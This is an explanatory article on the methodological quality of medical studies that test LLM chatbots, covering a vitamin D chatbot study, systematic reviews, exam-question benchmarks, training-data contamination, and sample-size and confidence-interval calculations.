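# The quality of medical studies that test AI chatbots, and what alignment researchers can learn from them

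## The typical study, and the research that examines such studies

Since late 2022, clinicians have published thousands of papers in which they put medical questions to a chatbot and grade its answers. They are testing a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. A chatbot is a product built on an LLM. For example, ChatGPT is a chatbot, and GPT-5.5 is one of the LLMs that OpenAI has used in it. An expert evaluation study is a paper in which domain experts, here mostly clinicians, put questions or cases to an LLM and judge the answers. If the chatbot's task is to summarise clinical evidence or give health advice, the paper is a chatbot health advice study. This subtype has its own reporting guideline, CHART, which is a checklist of what a paper must state so that readers can judge and repeat the study.

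A smaller body of meta-research, meaning research on published papers, examines these studies. Meta-researchers record how many questions the clinicians asked, which model they tested, who scored the answers and how much of this they reported. They assess the quality of the evidence, which doesn't settle whether chatbots are good at medicine, because a weak study can still reach a true conclusion.

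Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and to detect when they do not. It relies heavily on people judging what models write, so a large stock of answers that doctors have already graded looks useful. How useful it is depends on how the clinicians conducted their studies, which is easiest to see by following one study.

### One study from start to finish

*Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots answer parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency in children. The team works in the clinical nutrition department of a children's hospital in Suzhou, China. The topic includes routine questions, such as whether a formula-fed baby needs extra vitamin D, and emergencies, such as seizures from low calcium, which need hospital care.

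The researchers drew 92 candidate questions from Google Trends and Baidu Index (which track what people search for), parents' forums, patient-education materials, clinical guidelines and discussion among experts. They then dropped duplicates, questions about particular products and questions only a specialist would ask, which left 44. Nine of these concern symptoms and signs, eight risk factors, eight prevention and dosage, and seven testing. Only one deals with overdose and one with emergency care, although wrong answers on these topics would presumably do the most harm. No parent checked the list, so Shi and colleagues call it expert-curated and don't claim that it represents what parents need.

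They put each question once to each of five services: ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qianwen 3.6-Plus, DeepSeek V4 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0 Pro. They collected the 220 answers between 10 and 15 May 2026. They entered each question in a new chat on the service's ordinary public page, after a fixed instruction to use plain language and to state clearly when a child needs medical evaluation or urgent care. The instruction and question together make up the prompt, the text the model receives.

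Researchers can also reach many models through an API, a programming interface that lets them choose the model version (the exact release) and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The public page offers much less control. The team could not confirm which variant of DeepSeek V4 had answered its questions, and Doubao's most recent update fell on the last day of data collection. The team also asked each question only once, so it could not measure stochasticity, the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Some of the 220 answers would probably have been different if the team had asked again, but it cannot tell how many from its data.

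Five health professionals with expertise in nutrition, pediatrics and child health communication scored the answers, in random order and with the chatbots' names removed. Their reference standard, which defines a correct answer, was a table that the team had drawn up from pediatric guidelines before querying the chatbots. Where guidelines disagree, the raters looked for cautious and transparent advice and did not require a single number. They marked each answer safe or unsafe, gave it one to five points for accuracy and for empathy, and completed four older instruments for judging health information. One of these, DISCERN, has 16 items and a maximum score of 80. A website computed six readability scores.

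The raters agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how consistently independent raters score the same answers, was 0.84 for safety, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Chatbot | Accuracy (median, 1–5) | Empathy (median, 1–5) | DISCERN (median, 16–80) | US school grade needed to read the answer (mean, Flesch-Kincaid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 4.5 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
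| Gemini | 4.0 | 4.2 | 63.8 | 11.0 |
| Qianwen | 4.8 | 4.0 | 68.2 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek | 4.0 | 5.0 | 65.5 | 10.2 |
| Doubao | 4.8 | 5.0 | 68.6 | 14.3 |

No chatbot scored best on every measure. To judge how meaningful these gaps were, the team ranked the five chatbots on each question and computed Kendall's W, which is 0 when the ranking changes haphazardly from question to question and 1 when it is always the same. W was 0.20 for accuracy and 0.07 for empathy, so the order varied considerably between questions even though both differences were statistically significant. The chatbots differed most consistently in the school grade in the last column, where W was 0.64. That grade comes from a formula that counts words and syllables and doesn't require a clinician.

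The raters judged 20 of the 220 answers (9.1%) unsafe by majority vote. ChatGPT had the highest share of safe answers (95.5%, with two of 44 unsafe) and Doubao the lowest (86.4%, with six of 44 unsafe). The difference was not statistically significant, but Shi and colleagues caution against reading this as proof that the chatbots are equally safe. They made no power calculation, which estimates in advance how many questions a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

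The recurrent faults in answers marked "unsafe" included blaming vitamin D for vague symptoms, recommending tests too broadly, encouraging parents to diagnose from the look of a child's bones, and treating laboratory thresholds too rigidly. These are real faults, but a reader who sees only "9.1% unsafe" may imagine something more dramatic. Answers could also be marked unsafe for failing to direct an emergency to urgent care, but the fixed instruction had already told every chatbot to say when urgent care is needed. A parent would probably not add that instruction, so the figure may be lower than it would be in ordinary use.

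The JAMA benchmarks, published in 1997 for judging medical websites, award one point each for authorship, attribution, disclosure and currency. The chatbots' median scores ranged from 0.2 to about 1 out of 4. Many chatbot answers carry no byline or date, so a low score is weak evidence about their medical content. Researchers call this issue construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

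Shi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots differ by domain, that the findings are exploratory, and that clinicians should stay involved when advice is high-risk or individual. They call their study a "single-run, time-specific snapshot", which seems right.

The Suzhou study has a set-up typical of the field, with a few dozen questions, public chat pages and a small panel of raters, but its execution is better than usual. In *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 earlier papers and found that only 21 judged answers against clinical guidelines and only 16 mentioned blinding the raters. The Suzhou team cites two other papers from 2026 on nearly the same subject, one with 22 parents' questions on rickets for three LLMs and one that included 15 vitamin D questions for ChatGPT.

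### How the literature grew

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the first medical tests of it used examinations. In February 2023 Kung and colleagues published *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, a test on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and Gilson and colleagues published a similar one the same year. Researchers have continued to run such tests, and the meta-analysis *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (2025) included 41 of them. Papers with human graders soon outnumbered the exam papers. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* reviewed 142 evaluations from January to September 2023, of which 80 had medical professionals judge the answers and 53 used examination questions. By that September, PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, listed more than 1,000 publications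 on ChatGPT (Temsah and colleagues, *ChatGPT surpasses 1000 publications on PubMed*).

Two recent counts show how quickly research on large language models in medicine has grown. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. They report about 3.2 papers a day, though their total and dates give about 3.4. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, counted 52 PubMed records in the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026. The later count is about 26 a day and is probably too low, because PubMed takes time to index new papers. Their fitted trend shows output growing by 27% each quarter, or doubling about every nine months.

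Most of the gap between three papers a day and twenty-six a day comes from the periods measured. Chen and colleagues averaged over 45 months, the first eleven of which came before ChatGPT existed, and they stopped before the busiest quarters. The count by Bin Tareaf and colleagues comes to about nine a day when averaged over its full three and a half years.

The remaining difference comes largely from what each team counted. Chen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies in clinical medicine. Bin Tareaf and colleagues kept reviews and commentaries because they wanted to measure the mix of study types, among other things. They also searched fourteen domains, including research support and AI governance, so many of their 11,628 records are not tests of a chatbot. They could find a model with a known release date in the title or abstract of only about half the records.

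The number of papers a search finds also depends on the database. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only PubMed, which covers computer science incompletely. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a broader review, searched five databases on a single day in January 2025. PubMed returned 1,201 records, Scopus 3,273 and the preprint server arXiv 18,128. These are raw hits before any screening, but a fifteenfold spread is reason not to quote any single figure as the size of this literature. The PubMed series is the better guide to the rate of growth, since the same search produced every quarter's figure. The count by Chen and colleagues is closer to the number of actual studies.

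There is less evidence for why the surge happened than for its size. Huo and colleagues link it to patients' interest in getting medical advice from chatbots. In *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, a 2024 preprint later published in the journal JAMA, Bedi, Liu and colleagues remark that new technologies tend to attract "widespread and often unfocussed experimentation". Both teams offer their explanations in passing, and neither tested them.

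Such studies can face few formal hurdles, as one example shows. For *Assessing the Quality and Reliability of ChatGPT's Responses to Radiotherapy-Related Patient Queries*, Grilo, Marques and colleagues (2025) put 40 common questions about radiotherapy to two versions of ChatGPT and collected all the answers in four days. The study was exempt from approval by an ethics board because it involved no patients, and the researchers needed no permission to use the answers because ChatGPT is open to everyone. The study did require time from 16 radiotherapy specialists, who rated the answers on paper, without internet access. This one case doesn't show how much of the growth in such studies is due to the low hurdles.

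### How the reviews work, and how far to trust them

Most of what anyone can say about these thousands of papers comes from a handful of reviews, which produce their percentages in three steps. Reviewers first search one or more databases for a string of terms. They then screen the results, discarding duplicates and papers that don't fit their criteria. Finally, they extract data by recording the same facts about every remaining paper. Reviewers can screen and extract by hand, with an LLM or with a fixed set of text patterns, and each method produces different kinds of errors.

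Huo and colleagues reviewed the studies by hand. With a librarian's help, they searched three databases on 27 October 2023. Two researchers independently screened 7,752 records, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and a third settled disagreements. The team recorded how investigators in the remaining 137 studies had chosen the chatbot, questioned it and judged its answers. Reading whole papers is the review's great strength, because abstracts seldom include details such as the number of chat windows or the training of raters. The team did not grade the quality of the studies because no validated tool for doing so existed.

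Some of their counts do not add up, however. The main table lists 3 studies that tested their prompts beforehand and 136 that did not, which makes 139, although there were only 137 studies. The rows for standardised prompts (20 and 119) also add up to 139. Those for open and closed models (2 and 136) add up to 138, though a single study might have tested both kinds. The table counts three studies with a power calculation but cites five. These discrepancies do not affect the broad findings, but a figure like 2.2% is best read as "a few studies", and no conclusion should depend on the difference between three and five.

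Bedi and colleagues also relied on human readers. They searched PubMed and Web of Science for work from January 2022 to 19 February 2024, including preprints. Three reviewers sorted 519 studies by type of data, healthcare task, language task, quality measured and medical specialty. The team found no categories in consistent use, so they built their own from existing lists of medical competencies and from frameworks for testing language models. Their percentages depend on how they defined those categories. For instance, a study in which a chatbot explains a treatment could plausibly count as patient education or as communication with patients.

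By 2025, Chen and colleagues argued, the volume of studies had made manual curation difficult, so they used an LLM to help with their review. This allows a review to cover more studies but introduces a different kind of error. If a model mislabelled one study in twenty, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would make about 230 mistakes across 4,609 studies. That would hardly affect a category of 1,800 but could swamp a category of 19, the number of prospective randomised trials that Chen and colleagues report. How far to trust the small categories in such a review therefore depends on how much people have checked them.

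Bin Tareaf and colleagues wrote 53 text patterns, rather than using an LLM, to find the names of model families in titles and abstracts. They took the study design from the labels that PubMed's indexers attach. They used the matches to calculate evaluation lag, the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. Anyone can rerun their code and get the same answer, which isn't guaranteed with human readers or an LLM. But the lag figures leave out papers that name their model only in the methods section. Patterns for names such as "Gemini" and "Claude" can also match trial acronyms and anatomical abbreviations. When the team audited the eleven names most prone to this problem, 9.9% of the matches looked doubtful, equivalent to 2.0% of all records. The team discloses that it registered the study only after finishing the analysis. The paper also gives the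 share of records without an identifiable region as 12.0% in the results and 19.0% in the limitations, though this inconsistency doesn't affect the findings on growth or lag.

| Review | Literature covered | Size | Who or what sorted the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | Chatbot health advice studies, searched October 2023 | 137 studies | People, reading full texts |
| Bedi and colleagues | Evaluations of LLMs in health care, January 2022 to February 2024, preprints included | 519 studies | Three human reviewers |
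| Chen and colleagues | Peer-reviewed studies in clinical medicine, January 2022 to September 2025 | 4,609 studies | People with the help of an LLM |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | PubMed records, January 2023 to June 2026, reviews and commentaries included | 11,628 records | Text patterns on titles and abstracts, plus PubMed's own labels |

Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, took a narrower approach, checking papers from leading medical journals against MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist of the minimum that an accuracy study of an LLM should report. The choice of journals limits how far the findings apply to the field as a whole. It seems likely, though not certain, that leading journals have stricter requirements than others. If so, the omissions found there are probably at least as common elsewhere.

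A review's definitions can affect its result as much as its method of reading papers. Huo and colleagues found one study in 137 that fully described the version of its model, whereas Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or an equivalent detail in 67.8% of the records that named a model. Both figures can be right, because Huo and colleagues applied a strict standard to papers from the first year of ChatGPT, while Bin Tareaf and colleagues covered papers up to mid-2026 and accepted a version number, an access date or a setting such as temperature. Huo and colleagues also noted under their table that 59 of the ChatGPT papers stated whether they had used 3.5 or 4.

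All these reviews measure what researchers reported, which can differ from what they did. For example, a team may have hidden the chatbots' names from its raters without mentioning it. For someone trying to repeat the study, this omission is as bad as not hiding the names, but it doesn't show whether the scores are biased.

The reviews also overlap. The search periods of Huo and Bedi fall almost entirely within the period that Chen and colleagues covered, so many of the same papers probably appear in two or three of the reviews, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be. Age is the larger problem for the two hand-read reviews. They contain the closest reading anyone has done, but their coverage ends in February 2024 at the latest. Practice may have improved or worsened since then, and the second quarter of 2026 alone accounts for a fifth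 of the PubMed records that Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected.

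## What the chatbots are asked: exam questions, invented cases and patient records

Clinicians test chatbots mainly with exam questions, questions that patients often ask, invented cases and the records of real patients. The choice of material limits what a study can show, however carefully the team scores the answers.

### Four kinds of test material

Exam questions are the easiest to use. Most are multiple-choice, so a computer can score the answers against the official key. Researchers often combine them into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone can run on any model. MedQA, for example, draws on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). A high score shows that a model can pick the right option from a short list after an examiner has selected the relevant facts. Exam questions are the usual test in some specialties. *Systematic Review on Large Language Models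 in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers 60 papers. In 31 of them, researchers used standardised questions, mostly from training exams or board-style tests. In another 22, they asked for free-text answers to common patient questions or clinical scenarios.

Patient questions, such as the 44 on vitamin D in the Suzhou study, test how well a chatbot explains and advises. Chen and colleagues found that communicating with patients and educating them was the most common task in their review, at 17% of the total. These questions seldom have a single correct answer, so people must judge the replies. Researchers' questions are also more complete than much of what patients type. A worried parent asking about a formula-fed baby, for example, may forget to give the baby's age.

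A vignette is a short written patient case, usually invented for a test. Vignettes let researchers present emergencies that are too rare to wait for, or change one detail and see whether the chatbot's answer changes. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, where researchers gave 21 models 29 standardised cases in stages. Medical students scored the models' output at each stage against the MSD Manual, a clinical reference work.

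Whoever writes a vignette has already chosen which facts to include, but finding those facts is a large part of a doctor's job. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, cites research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% on dialogues with a patient.

Real patient records include irrelevant details and lack some relevant ones, unlike vignettes. Studies of tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment, use such records. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* covers 31 of these studies, with 3,845 patients. In 29 of them, researchers compared the model's recommendation with the board's decision. Agreement with the board is a sensible measure, but the board could have been wrong, or two treatments could have been equally good. Most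 of the studies used past cases, so researchers couldn't observe how a patient would have fared on the model's choice.

Patient records also take more work to use. For MedAlign, a Stanford project, clinicians wrote instructions about particular patients' electronic records, and physicians judged the models' responses. *Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that this took many hours of physicians' time and that agreement among the physicians was hard to assess.

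### How many studies use patient data

Chen and colleagues sorted their 4,609 studies into three groups. The largest, with 1,857 studies (40%), used simulated scenarios. Another 1,704 (37%) used exam-style tasks, and 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients. Only 19 of those 1,048, or about one in 240 of all the studies, were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance and then follow what happens.

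In the review of 519 studies that Bedi, Liu and colleagues published in JAMA in January 2025, the share using data from real patient care was much lower, at 5%, or about 26 studies. According to Stanford HAI, the rest used a mix of exam questions, vignettes and questions written by experts. About half of the evaluations tested medical knowledge, mainly through licensing exams. Very few tested administrative work. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that the review found one study (0.2%) on billing codes and one on prescriptions.

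One reason for the gap between 5% and 23% is timing. The earlier review stops in February 2024, when the field was new and exam questions were the quickest thing to try. Chen and colleagues continued to September 2025, by which time more teams had probably obtained access to patient records. But timing alone could explain the gap only if the use of patient data rose sharply. If a quarter of Chen's studies came from the earlier period and 5% of those used patient data, about 29% of the later ones would have had to use it, a nearly sixfold rise in a year and a half.

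Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. One team counted "real patient care data" and the other "real-world patient data", which sounds broader. A published case report, for instance, describes a real patient but isn't the record a clinician works from, so reviewers could reasonably classify it either way. The two teams also reviewed different sets of papers, since only Bedi, Liu and colleagues included preprints, and the LLM that helped Chen's team may have misclassified some realistic scenarios as real ones.

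*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a third, higher figure. It found that 40% of the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs over five years relied on hospital data, and 60% on public benchmarks built from exams. Heavily cited papers are an unusual sample, and their authors probably have better access to hospital data than most. The 23% is the most current estimate for clinical research as a whole, but other reviewers might define the category it depends on more narrowly.

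### What an exam score measures

Exam scores raise the same problem of construct validity as the JAMA benchmarks in the Suzhou study. Researchers have checked licensing exams against the later careers of the people who took them. Those people had also spent years examining patients, so the ones who passed tend to have skills that the exam never tested. A model can have the knowledge without those skills. The same score may therefore justify a conclusion about a medical graduate but not about a chatbot.

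Alaa and colleagues used records from a large academic medical center to test whether models that answer exam questions correctly also get patient cases right. For each MedQA question, they took the correct answer, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten physicians' notes that listed it under "Assessment and Plan". They measured each model's accuracy on the exam questions and on the patient cases, then calculated a conditional accuracy, α, which is the probability that a model is right on a patient case given that it was right on the matching exam question. If exam success guaranteed success with patients, α would be 1.

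GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the patient cases, with an α of 0.29. Its success on an exam question was therefore almost no help in predicting how it would do on the matching patients. Llama 3, an older model from Meta, scored 54% on the exam and 48% on the cases, with an α of 0.56. Across the seven models in the results, the rank correlation between exam scores and patient-case scores is close to zero.

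The experiment was a proof of concept, and several things other than missing knowledge could have lowered the scores on patient notes. Only the exam questions came with answer options, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge that two cases with the same correct answer may not be clinically similar. Exam results predicted performance on patient cases better for some models than for GPT-4. Orpomed, a specialised medical model, was right on 24% of patient cases overall but on 38% of those whose exam question it had answered correctly. All these models are now old. The result is good evidence that exam scores need checking against patient data, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is today.

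In the review of 39 benchmarks, leading models also scored lower on tests meant to resemble practice (45–69%) than on tests of knowledge (84–90%). But the two kinds of test use different questions and scoring rules, and a harder exam would also have lowered scores. To measure the effect of the exam format, researchers have to keep the questions the same and change only the format.

### What happens when researchers alter the questions

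Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The team gave six models both versions of these 68 questions and prompted them to reason step by step. They reasoned that a model that works out the answer should notice when it is missing, while one that matches familiar patterns would pick an option that looks right.

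Every model did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell the least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell the most, from 55 to 29. OpenAI's o3-mini, which like DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 65 to 54. The other three models each answered between 18 and 25 fewer questions correctly, though the paper's text and table don't match on which model's score fell by how much.

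Bedi, Jiang and colleagues read this as a sign that the models rely on patterns. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. A model may avoid "none of the above" because it has learned that this option is rarely correct in exams. Many medical questions also ask for the best next step, and once that answer is removed, the second best can look acceptable, though the clinician's check should have removed most such cases. The team didn't test people on the altered questions, so we don't know how far doctors' scores would have dropped.

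A larger experiment on Polish exams supports the idea that the new option itself affects the scores. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) collected 38,431 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and were able to alter 68% of them. In some, they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct", much as the American team had done. One of the 21 models, MediPhi-Instruct, did better on the altered questions than on the originals, which Lasik and colleagues traced to its tendency to choose the "none" option.

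They also altered questions in which each option stands for a combination of statements, such as "1 and 3 are true", so that models had to list every true statement themselves. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones. Some of that fall comes from stricter scoring. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time when choosing among five options, but about 3% of the time when picking which of five statements are true.

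Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, withheld the answer options altogether. They tested fourteen models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. It fell most for the two models built specially for medicine. However, a question that asks for "the most appropriate" treatment can have several defensible answers when no options are listed. Another LLM marked the replies against the original key, so some defensible answers may have been marked wrong. Lasik and colleagues selected questions that make sense without options, and their best model still averaged only 63%.

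| Experiment | Change to the questions | Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi, Jiang and colleagues | Correct option replaced with "None of the other answers" | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 |
| Bedi, Jiang and colleagues | Same | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 42.6 |
| Lasik and colleagues | "None" option, or list all correct answers or statements | Qwen3.5-122B | 77.3 | 47.0 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Options withheld | Average across models | 82.3 | 50.9 |

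Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that multiple-choice scores overstate what a model can produce unaided. They separate reasoning from recall less convincingly, because a model could reason well and still do badly on an unfamiliar format, or recall the answer to an open question without reasoning.

### Whether the model has seen the questions before

A model may also do well on an exam because the questions were in its training data. Test-data independence means that the test items were absent from the training data and that the researchers did not use them to tune the prompt. Ko and colleagues reviewed 159 studies in leading journals. In 76 of them, the researchers took test material from the internet, and in 43 of these they gave the exact web addresses. Only 21 of the 159 studies (13.2%) clearly reported whether the test items were independent. The other 138 may still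 have used independent test items. Clinicians often cannot find out whether a model was trained on the questions, because developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail.

Published exam questions are especially likely to be in an LLM's training data, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and popular question sets appear on many sites, often with the answers. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) trained models further on medical question sets and then removed some of the answer options. The models regenerated 14% to 21% of them. Because the study deliberately trained the models on these questions, it shows that models can memorise exam items, but not how often commercial models have done so. A hospital's private records are much less likely to be in training data, as are new vignettes until somebody publishes them.

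Many teams concede that the models may have seen the test questions during training. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, for example, states that it cannot exclude prior exposure to its question banks. Other teams argue that a model could not have seen questions released after its training cutoff. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* tested a version of GPT-4 with a training cutoff of September 2021 on 325 USMLE questions released in June 2022. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the developer's stated cutoff and on the questions being new when they were released.

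A better design compares exams from before and after the training cutoff. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* does this with the Japanese national exams of 2019 and 2025. Japan's health ministry released the 2025 questions on 28 April of that year, after the cutoffs of all four models. There is still a small risk that the questions were in the training data, because candidates had already seen them and unofficial copies could have circulated before the release.

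The evidence so far suggests that memorisation explains less of the high scores than feared. Lasik and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the 2015, 2020 and 2026 Polish exams and applied a test that estimates whether a model has seen a text. Exposure was not much lower for the newest exam, although it should have been if memorisation were driving the results. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. The strongest models reconstructed one question in four, but they answered the others about as accurately. The researchers caution that a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and that a failed reconstruction doesn't prove the question was new to it.

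*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* looked for contamination across 24 sittings of the German exams. GPT-5.4 scored between 96.5% and 100% on every one. Such steady scores are reassuring, but they are so close to the maximum that any advantage from having memorized the questions would be hard to detect.

### Comparisons with clinicians

Many studies also compare the chatbots with humans. Chen and colleagues counted 1,046 such comparisons and reported that LLMs outperformed humans in 33% of them. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and on the humans' level of training.

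This figure does not show that a chatbot has a one-in-three chance of beating a doctor. The other 67% of comparisons can include draws as well as losses, and small studies produce many draws because they cannot detect modest differences. A single study can also contribute many comparisons based on the same questions, such as nine if it tests three models against three groups of clinicians.

It also matters which people a chatbot is compared with. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on a Highly-specialized Topic, Radiation Oncology Physics* (2023), every model outscored the non-experts, but only GPT-4 outscored the medical physicists, who still did better on questions that required mathematics. When the researchers combined the physicists' answers by taking the most common answer to each question, the physicists' score rose by 23%. Combining a model's repeated answers in the same way would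 have helped very little, because it tended to give the same answer each time. Hospitals often have several physicists, and GPT-4 might outscore one of them but not the group.

Researchers also decide what the humans may use. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians brought dilemmas from their own practice and rated three models' answers against one prepared by a trained literature researcher, who could search every public source of medical evidence but could not use an LLM. That is a very different comparison from one with a doctor who takes a multiple-choice test from memory. Neither comparison measures how well a clinician does with a chatbot's help, which requires a separate kind of trial.

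An average over such different comparisons depends on which ones researchers chose to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models won 60% of comparisons on exams and 10% on realistic tasks. The overall figure would be 35% if half the comparisons used exams and 50% if four-fifths did, even though no model had improved. The 33% fairly describes the comparisons published up to September 2025, but comparing a model with doctors requires results for one task, one type of clinician and one model.

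### Where exam questions and invented cases are enough

Researchers have good reasons to use exams and vignettes anyway. *OpenMedEval*, which tested 172 open-source models on 326,000 questions, points out that medical professionals and regulators have already validated official exam questions. Clinicians could not grade free-text answers on that scale. Standard questions also let other teams repeat a test and compare new models with old ones, which is rarely possible with private records.

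Privacy is another practical reason for using exam questions and invented patients instead of real records. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that protected health information generally cannot leave a hospital's control, so clinical teams can often use only models that run on the hospital's own machines. A study based on records may have to leave out the strongest commercial models.

These arguments hold when the claim is narrow. An exam can show whether a new model knows more pharmacology than its predecessor, as long as both score well below the maximum. Low scores are more informative than high ones, since a model that can't pick the right drug from four options is unlikely to name it after reading a cluttered record. Vignettes work well for finding out what causes an answer to change, because researchers can write two cases that differ only in the patient's age or sex, and real records seldom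 come in such pairs.

The advantages of exam questions are smaller than they look. Answer keys can go out of date or depend on the answer options. When medical experts checked answers to the open-ended Polish questions, they rejected the question itself in 167 of 1,200 samples. Exams are also little help in comparing the leading models when they all score close to 100%. None of the arguments for exams supports a claim that a chatbot is ready to treat patients. Alaa and colleagues defend benchmarks as the easiest way to evaluate new models, but they want hospitals to check each benchmark against their own records and publish only how well it predicts performance there, so that the records stay private.

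## How many questions are asked and how often each is repeated

Researchers can learn little about a chatbot from only a few questions, even well-chosen ones. Chen and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the 4,609 studies in their review had a sample size below 30. Some of those samples are cases or patients rather than questions, but teams typically ask a few dozen questions when clinicians grade free-text answers. Ramadanov, Penchev and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight studies in which surgeons graded ChatGPT's answers about a keyhole operation on the hip (*ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*). Each team asked 10 to 30 questions and had two to ten raters score the answers.

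Few teams calculate in advance how many questions they need. Huo and colleagues found only three power calculations among the 137 studies they reviewed. Shi and colleagues based their sample size on their final set of 44 questions because they had no reliable earlier estimate of how much the chatbots would differ.

### How much 30 questions can show

Suppose a chatbot answers 24 of 30 questions (80%) correctly. A different 30 questions, equally well chosen, would probably have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. The usual textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it gives 66% to 94%.

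*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated tests to show that this formula works badly in small samples. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though 30 correct answers don't prove that the model never errs. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can compute, or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval runs from 63% to 91% for 24 correct answers out of 30, and from 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

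Harmful answers are harder to study because they are rarer. If a chatbot gives harmful answers at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10% and n is 30, this chance is about 4%, so a team that finds no harmful answers in 30 can barely rule out a harm rate of 10%. If none of n answers are harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a team therefore needs about 3,000 answers, none of them harmful. A rater who spends two minutes on each would need 100 hours to check them.

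| Questions, each asked once | 95% Wilson interval if 80% of answers are correct | Highest plausible harm rate if no answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% to 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3% |
| 300 | 75% to 84% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 79% to 81% | 0.1% |

Three of the eight studies in the hip arthroscopy review rated safety, and raters judged all 69 answers safe. Ramadanov and colleagues pooled these into a safety estimate of 100%, with an interval starting at 97.1%, and put "safe" in their title. By the rule of three, 69 safe answers are consistent with a harm rate of up to 4.3%. One team asked both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 12 questions, so there were at most 57 different questions, which raises the limit to 5.3%. Ramadanov and colleagues note that the studies included no high-risk or ambiguous scenarios, where harmful advice seems most likely.

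These calculations assume that the questions are a random sample from a larger population, such as everything patients ask about hip arthroscopy. Researchers rarely sample that way. Ramadanov and colleagues rated all eight studies at high risk of bias because of how the teams had selected their questions, and in two of them ChatGPT had written the questions. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table suggests.

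### Comparing two chatbots

A comparison needs more questions than a single score, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose one model truly answers 80% of questions correctly and another 90%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If each model gets its own set of questions, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

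The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. With only 30 questions per model, the team would detect the difference about one time in five. Otherwise, it would report "no significant difference" between a model that fails on 20% of questions and one that fails on 10%.

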